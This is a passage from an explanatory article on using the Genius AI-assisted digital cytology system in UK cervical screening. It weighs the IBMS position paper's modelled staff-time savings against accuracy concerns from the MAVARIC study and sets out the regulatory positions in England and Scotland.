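Britain's interest comes mainly from its shortage of cytology staff. The IBMS position paper gives estimates from a model, published in *BMJ Open* in 2026, of how much time Genius would save in England. Reviewing and reporting 479,125 slides a year would take 31,842 staff hours with Genius instead of 103,151 by microscope, a reduction of 69%. The average time per slide would fall from 12.9 minutes to 4.0.

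The model drew on published studies, NHS laboratory data, a service evaluation in Bristol and expert opinion. It left out the time and cost of scanning, data storage, training and the changeover. It also had no separate pathway for slides that Genius can't process, which local estimates put at under 1% to 4%. If 4% needed a full manual reading, the saving would fall to about 66%, so this omission matters little. The assumed reading times had the greatest effect on the result.

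More importantly, the model assumed that Genius and manual reading were equally accurate. In MAVARIC, guided reading was also much faster but found 8% fewer cases of CIN2+. The model therefore can't show whether Genius has overcome that problem. The IBMS paper acknowledges the assumption but does not mention MAVARIC or FocalPoint.

The IBMS nevertheless considers the evidence sufficient for controlled use in NHS laboratories, with independent evaluation. It wants this use to be "human-led", with trained staff responsible for interpreting and reporting results. That would rule out the proposal by AICyte's developers to archive slides on a machine's decision alone. It would allow a system like Genius, but the term "human-led" doesn't specify how much of a slide a person must examine.

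The institute also asks that any staff time saved go toward training, quality checks and difficult cases, and not automatically lead to job cuts. It wants the rules to favor no manufacturer, although it produced its 2024 paper on digital cytology with Hologic. The British Association for Cytopathology's *New study highlights the potential of AI assisted digital cytology* also presents AI as support for skilled staff and notes that the predicted savings still need testing in NHS laboratories.

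The UK National Screening Committee has not recommended digital cytology for routine use. In 2023 it endorsed using digital images to examine tissue samples in the bowel, breast and cervical screening programs, but that decision did not cover cervical cells. The committee is now reviewing the evidence on digital cytology, and its research group has advised on what a proposed evaluation in North Bristol would need to show.

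Scotland has gone further, approving digital cytology in principle if a validation shows that it is no worse than current practice. Scotland's earlier evaluation of the ThinPrep imager relied on slide grades. Comparing tissue-confirmed CIN2+ cases would make the new validation a stronger test, especially if some women with negative results also had colposcopy or later follow-up.
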